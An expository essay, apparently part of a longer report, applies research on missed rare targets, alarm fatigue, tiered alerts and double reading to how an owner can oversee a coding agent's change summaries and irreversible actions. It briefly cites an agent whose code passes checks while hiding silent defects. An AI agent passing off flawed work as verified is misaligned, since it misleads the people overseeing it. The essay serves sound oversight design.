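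Hasty keypresses are less likely to explain misses when experts take their time. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's ordinary screening work over nine months, which kept cancers at about 1% of cases. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read all 100 cases in one session, where half showed cancer, and missed 12%. The conditions also differed in that the first was real clinical work and the second was an experiment. But the doctors presumably cared more about apparently real patients, which should have lowered the miss rate in the clinic.

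*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combines 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets are rare, people still tell them from other items about as well, but they demand more evidence before reporting one. This increase in the evidence demanded was larger in experiments where people learned after every trial whether they had been right. A reader who opens one flagged change after another and finds each harmless gets similar feedback. The true effect may be smaller than the average, because the increase tended to be largest in small studies and fewer than half of the eligible comparisons had usable data.

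Researchers still disagree about why people miss rare targets. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026), a study of 60 people, attributes much of the effect to drifting attention. The rarity of each kind of target also seems to matter. In an airport screening game described in *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* (Association for Psychological Science), players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Deletions of a last weekly snapshot could be this kind of rare target, since the shop's owner might go years between them.

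These miss rates shouldn't be applied directly to text, because "Deleted the last weekly database snapshot" is not hard to see in the way a faint tumour is. But readers of text probably still tend to treat the next item like the previous fifty.

### Frequent alarms

With alarm fatigue, people stop looking, whereas with the low-prevalence effect they look and still miss the target. Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded every monitor alarm for 461 intensive-care patients and had nurses classify 12,671 heart-rhythm alarms. They describe the danger as staff missing a life-threatening event among all the other signals.

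*Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems* gives typical figures from earlier research: 86% to 99.5% of monitor alarms are false, intensive-care nurses face 150 to 400 alarms per patient per day, and some nurses ignore alarms or switch them off. If 99.5% of 300 daily alarms were false, one or two would be real. A nurse who ignored a particular alarm would nearly always be right, so telling staff to be more vigilant is a weak remedy.

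### Confident reviewers of an agent's work

Reviewers can also miss faults that are common. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people each complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed a visible check in two, and passed the check but contained a silent defect in two. In one task with a silent defect, the code ignored refunds when adding up a customer's balance. The instructions warned participants that the check covered only basic functions.

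Participants fixed 10 of 36 silent defects in the first round. After seeing how their solutions had performed, they fixed 18 of 35 in the second. In 34 of the 43 tasks with an unfixed defect (79%), they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5, so an owner will learn little by asking reviewers whether they are sure.

In 65 of the 71 tasks, participants did more than run the required check, but in 23 tasks the extra work was generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code. In another five, they produced a result that exposed the defect but didn't recognize it. These findings support giving the old value, the new value and the undo deadline in each entry of a change summary, so that the reader has something specific to judge. They are also a reason not to put "All servers passed their health checks" near the top, since a reader may treat that line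 as these participants treated the passing check.

A visible failure seemed to make people more alert, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a failed check, and 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues call this finding suggestive because only six people contributed to the second figure and the defects varied greatly in difficulty.

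Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks in which they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks in which they missed it, although some of the extra time must have gone to the repair. If each flagged change took 10.8 minutes to investigate, ten would take nearly two hours.

### How strict the rules have to be

Suppose the shop's owner will examine ten flagged changes per task, though a busy owner may stop sooner. Suppose also that the rules catch all three high-consequence changes and wrongly flag a share f of the other 11,997 records, which gives 11,997 × f false flags. The last column below is calculated as if the list were in no useful order, so the ten changes the owner examines are a random selection.

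| False-flag rate | False flags | Share of flags that are real | Chance that the ten include all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 240 | 1.2% | 0.005% |
| 0.5% | 60 | 4.8% | 0.3% |
| 0.1% | 12 | 20% | 26% |
| 0.058% | 7 | 30% | 100% |

Even if a rule set classifies 98% of routine records correctly, the owner would have an 88% chance of seeing none of the three dangerous changes.

The last row comes from a simple condition. If the reader examines m items and k of the N records are dangerous, everything fits when

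k + f × (N − k) ≤ m, so f ≤ (m − k) / (N − k)

For the shop, f can be at most 7 / 11,997, or about one routine record in 1,700. At that rate, a task would produce seven false flags on average, but if false flags occurred independently, about 40% of tasks would produce more than seven. Keeping 95% of tasks within the limit would require an average of about four, or one false flag in 3,000 routine records. Real false flags tend to come in bursts, because a rule that misfires on one package file will misfire on thousands, so the owner should look at the worst tasks as well as the average.

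The shop's rules easily meet this standard, with two false flags in 11,997 records (0.017%). The rate is 1.7% when only the 117 harmless one-off changes are counted, because the other 11,880 records were easy. Comparisons between two sets of rules should therefore use the number of false flags per task instead.

Stricter flagging rules may exclude a real danger, but they can still help an owner who reads only a few items find more of the dangerous changes. For example, a loose set of rules might flag all three dangerous changes along with 240 harmless ones, while a strict set flags only two of the three along with seven harmless ones. An owner who reads up to ten items in random order would find an average of 0.12 dangerous changes with the loose rules and two with the strict ones. If the loose list is well ranked, however, the owner could find all three at the top.

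The owner's experience also builds up over many tasks. If the agent made dangerous changes in only one upgrade out of 20, and the rules raised two false flags in every upgrade, the owner would see 40 false flags and three real ones. Only 7% of the flags would be real, and laboratory observers miss many more targets at that rate than at 50%.

### Severity tiers and caps

A severity tier separates the few changes that the reader must examine from those the summary only lists. The best-known evidence comes from hospital software that warns doctors about dangerous drug combinations. *Tiering Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts by Severity Increases Compliance Rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009) compared such software with and without tiers. According to *Pharmacists' Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review*, clinicians accepted 100% of the most severe warnings with tiers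 and 34% without. The 100% may not reflect closer attention, because software that didn't let doctors override a warning would produce the same figure. The hospitals may also have differed in other ways.

Tiers stop working when too many items are in the top one. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* describes a large teaching hospital where the software issued 38,409 "very severe" warnings in about three years, and prescribers overrode 88.2% of them. One pair of drug types accounted for 49.8% of the warnings, so correcting a single rule might have removed a large share of them. The false warnings arose partly because the software ignored facts about the individual patient, much as a tagger makes mistakes when it ignores the old value of a setting.

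Readers can miss a dangerous change if it is rated too low. If they open only the critical tier and 10% of dangerous changes are in the tiers below, they will miss at least that 10%. There is also no agreed number of tiers to copy, and *Criteria for assessing high-priority drug-drug interactions for clinical decision support* found none for drug warnings. Two tiers would be enough for the shop, one for changes the owner must check before accepting the work and one for everything else.

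A cap on entries would keep the critical tier short, though the evidence for one is mostly indirect, from alarm fatigue and overridden drug warnings. Because a hard cap on a summary can hide critical changes, the owner should use the cap to decide when to revise the flagging rules. If the critical tier holds more than ten entries in a typical month's tasks, the owner narrows the rules that produce the most false flags. If one task really does produce more than ten critical changes, the owner delays acceptance until someone has time to read them all.

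### Separate confirmation for irreversible changes

An agent could also ask the owner before each irreversible change and wait for an answer. Of these remedies, only this one can prevent the damage instead of reporting it. But the tester study gives reason to doubt that such requests work well when they are frequent. Users also turn them off. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission prompts.

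A confirmation is more likely to be examined if it is rare and looks different from a routine request. The shop's upgrade would need only one or two confirmations. It may also help to let people take back an answer, as Fleck and Mitroff did with a correction key. The key removed well over half of the misses in their experiment, though people used it within seconds. The shop could hold every confirmed deletion for a day, much as Railway now delays deleting a volume for 48 hours, but nobody has shown that an administrator would notice a mistake the same evening.

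This remedy would miss a lot if used alone. Of the shop's three changes, only the deleted snapshot is clearly irreversible when the agent makes it. The owner can still reverse the other two that evening, so a program that asked only about irreversible actions might not ask about either. It would also miss a deletion that it wrongly classified as reversible.

### A second reader

The best evidence for using a second reader comes from breast cancer screening. *Cost-Effectiveness of Double Reading versus Single Reading of Mammograms* compared the two methods for 28,636 women. Double reading raised the share of cancers detected from 87.8% to 94.8%, while the share of women recalled for more tests rose only from 4.6% to 4.8%. It found 11 more cancers, about one for every 2,600 additional readings.

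The second reader helped less than expected if the two readers' misses were independent. In that case, two readers who each missed 12.2% of cancers would both miss only 1.5%, but double reading still missed 5.2%. Some cancers are hard for any reader to spot, and some of an agent's changes will be too. A vague entry such as "Adjusted backup settings" could mislead every reader.

The two people should work separately. In *It's not a tumor*, Corbett and Munneke had students look at each mammogram for half a second and rate from 0 to 100 how likely it was to show a tumour. Averaging two people's independent ratings improved detection. When Wolfe and other researchers had two people search together, it didn't help with rare targets, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*.

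A second reader who sees only what the first has dismissed may also find little. In the hospital with 38,409 severe drug warnings, pharmacists made a recommendation for 3.2% of the overridden warnings they reviewed. Prescribers accepted 79.2% of these recommendations, but the pharmacists had to read about 30 overrides for each one they made.

The shop would do better to have a second person check the 115 changes that no rule covers. An owner who examined ten of them at random would have less than a 9% chance of finding the one that mattered. A colleague could go through the whole list and write the missing rules. This would lead to more missed changes only if the owner read less carefully because a colleague was also checking, or accepted the work before the colleague had finished.

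### Measuring the shop's own readers

Instead of relying on figures from radiologists and paid testers, the owner could occasionally add an invented critical entry to a real summary and record whether the reader responds. Evans and colleagues suggest that hospitals could do something similar, routinely inserting known cases into screening work to measure how many their staff miss. In the mammogram study, the software revealed that a case was a test only when a radiologist tried to file an abnormal report. The shop's software should also reveal the invented entry when a reader accepts the work without questioning it, so that no false record remains.

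Invented entries might improve attention, since they make real-looking dangers more common. Wolfe and other researchers tested seven ways to help people find rare targets in the laboratory. The only one that worked was adding short bursts in which targets were frequent and observers learned whether they had been right. It also produced more false alarms. In the shop, readers would then spend more time questioning harmless changes, so the owner should track false alarms as well as missed entries.
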